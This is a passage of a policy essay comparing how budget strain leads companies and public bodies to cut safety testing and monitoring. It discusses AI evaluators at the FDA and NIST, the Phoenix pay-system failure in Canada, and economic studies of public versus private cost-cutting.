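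Barely a week later, the FDA began to reinstate whole teams of device reviewers. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff* reports that the digital health office got back two of the three people it had lost, and that reviewers of AI imaging software also returned. Device makers pay more than half of the device programme's $791 million budget through fees, and their trade association had objected to the cuts. Fees alone don't explain the rehiring, because industry pays the whole budget of the FDA's tobacco centre, which had lost about 100 people, and the agency made no apparent effort to bring them back. The AI device reviewers probably got their jobs back because device makers wanted quick reviews.

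That protection is limited because the FDA can collect fees only while its public funding stays above a set level. After a second round of cuts, Fortune (2025) reported concern that funding could fall low enough to disrupt the fee system.

#### NIST and its AI centre

NIST's first cuts were smaller than reported beforehand. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) describes reports that the government was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. This might have closed its AI Safety Institute, where most staff were on probation. Two weeks later NIST dismissed 73 people, of whom 42 worked on subsidies for chip factories and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

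NIST lost nearly ten times as many people to departures over the year as to the firings that made the news. By early 2026 it had shed more than 700 positions, mostly through resignations and paid offers to leave. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had lost about 89 people, or about 24% of its staff, and had 289 left. NIST as a whole lost about a fifth, only slightly less, so managers don't seem to have singled out the laboratory.

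The laboratory's director said it had narrowed its priorities to match. Its work on checking encryption products gives a rare measure of the effect of losing staff. The backlog there fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but the programme's manager thought it would have been much shorter without the departures. A tester can evidently lose staff and still improve if it also makes its process more efficient, so its output alone doesn't show how much a cut harmed its work.

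A court ruled that the government's firings of probationary staff were illegal but did not order the return of many of them. Even reinstatement doesn't always bring people back to work. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) reports that some reinstated scientists stayed on leave for months, in some cases until December 2025.

The AI Safety Institute survived and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of NIST and tests advanced models for safety and capabilities. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). If thorough testing of one advanced model costs $2 million, consistent with Cottier's guess of millions of dollars a year, testing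 five would use the centre's whole annual budget, leaving nothing for staff.

Congress may provide more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

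CAISSI also has problems that money wouldn't solve. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

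Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry. CAISI's budget is small, but there is no sign that it fell before the reports stopped. The loss of two directors and closer control from the White House explain why they stopped better than budget pressure does.

### Testing cut to fit a budget: Canada's Phoenix

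The launch of Phoenix, the system that pays Canada's federal employees, is a well-documented case of a public body cutting testing to stay within a budget, although the system does not use AI. The Auditor General of Canada (2018) traced the decisions in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*. The government approved C$155 million in 2009 to build and launch the system, but in 2012 the contractor, IBM, estimated that it would cost C$274 million.

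The executives in charge of Phoenix closed a gap of C$119 million by removing or postponing functions, shortening the schedule and cutting the number of people working on the project, instead of asking for more money. They later cancelled a trial in one department that would have helped show whether the system was ready, and they never tested it as a whole before it went live in early 2016. Phoenix then paid tens of thousands of employees too much, too little or nothing. The government had also replaced about 1,200 pay advisers in its departments with about 550 at a central office, so fewer people could correct the errors.

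The Auditor General found that the decision to launch was unreasonable given the information available at the time. One failed project is not enough to tell how often public bodies make such decisions, and a company with a fixed budget might have made the same choices. But an auditor could reconstruct these choices from government records, whereas what outsiders know about the shortening of OpenAI's tests comes mainly from anonymous sources.

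### Do public or private owners cut more?

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares how strongly private and public ownership encourage cost-cutting when a contract can't fully describe a service's quality. A manager can put effort into cutting costs, which may damage quality, and into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without the government's permission and keeps the savings, while a public manager needs approval and gets only part of any gain.

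Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs, measured in dollars, c(e) the money saved and b(e) the value of the quality lost. A prime mark (′) shows the effect of one more dollar of effort.

- Best for society: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1
- Private owner: c′(e) = 1
- Public manager: (λ ÷ 2) × (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1

The private owner cuts costs too much because the owner ignores the lost quality. The public manager takes that loss into account but cuts too little, because the manager splits the gain equally with the government and may have little bargaining power. That power depends on λ, the share of the gain, between 0 and 1, that the government would lose if the manager left.

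Suppose that doubling the savings takes four times the effort, that each dollar saved reduces quality by a fixed amount and that λ is 1. The private owner then does better than the public manager if each dollar saved costs patients less than 33 cents, and worse if it costs them more. At 10 cents, the private owner achieves 99% of the greatest possible net gain and the public manager 75%. At 50 cents, the private owner saves twice as much as would be best and the net gain falls to zero, while the public manager still achieves 75%.

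Cutting checks on an AI system may well be the harmful kind of saving, because customers rarely see the checks stop, though contract terms on tests and logs reduce the problem. In the model, private owners also have at least as much reason as public managers to improve quality, since they can sell the improvement. The probes that made screening much cheaper came from companies.

The best direct comparison of public and private owners suggests the opposite. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) compared how public and private facilities complied with two American environmental laws. It covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

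| Public facilities compared with private ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: likelihood of breaking clean-air rules | 9% higher |
| Power plants and hospitals: likelihood of a high-priority violation | 20% higher |
| Power plants and hospitals: likelihood of a fine after a violation | 20% lower |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% higher |
| Water utilities: likelihood of a monitoring violation | 29% higher |

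The last row matters most for AI, because a monitoring violation usually means a utility didn't test its water, or didn't report the results, as the law required. Konisky and Teodoro argue that public owners risk more politically by raising prices or taxes to pay for compliance, and that regulators have less power over them. Regulators can't credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply, and a fine would come out of public money. The study is observational, so public and private facilities may differ in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

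The theory and the evidence can both be right. Hart and colleagues consider quality that nobody has written down, while Konisky and Teodoro measured compliance with written rules. Companies may therefore be more likely to cut safety work that no contract or law requires, and public bodies more likely to neglect checks that a law does require, because the consequences of a breach are milder for them. M-25-21 seems to fit the second pattern, since several agencies missed its deadline without any obvious penalty. But that doesn't show that companies would have done better under the same rule, and nobody appears to have compared public and private users of AI directly. The American Hospital Association's surveys could provide a first test, because they record who owns each hospital and whether it checks its predictive models.

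In the table below, "measured" means a count from a study or official records, "reported" means an account by officials, auditors or journalists, and "inferred" means a conclusion that nobody has tested.

| | Companies | Public bodies that use AI | Public bodies that test AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of strain | Revenue too low for costs already promised (reported) | Launch funds that end (inferred); late budgets and shutdowns (reported) | Yearly votes and changes of policy (reported) |
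| Speed of cuts | Days to months; X lost 30% of its trust and safety staff (measured) | Slow, as posts stay empty, except in a shutdown (inferred) | Days at the FDA (reported); about 24% of NIST's IT laboratory in a year (measured) |
| What goes first | Testing time before a launch (reported) | Trials and monitoring, judging by Phoenix and water utilities (inferred) | The newest staff, then lower-priority work (reported) |
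| Visibility | Very few figures on safety spending (reported) | Public inventories, but 15 of 20 had gaps or errors (measured) | Public budgets, but CAISSI has stopped publishing findings (reported) |
| Freedom to withdraw a system | Free to do so, but at the cost of revenue (inferred) | Can stop the tool but often not the service it supports (inferred) | The FDA can act against an unsafe device; CAISSI relies on voluntary agreements (reported) |
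| Outside checks | Evaluators whom the developer admits (reported); fines under EU law (reported) | Auditors and the press (reported); fewer fines than private owners under clean-air law (measured) | Questions from legislators (reported) |
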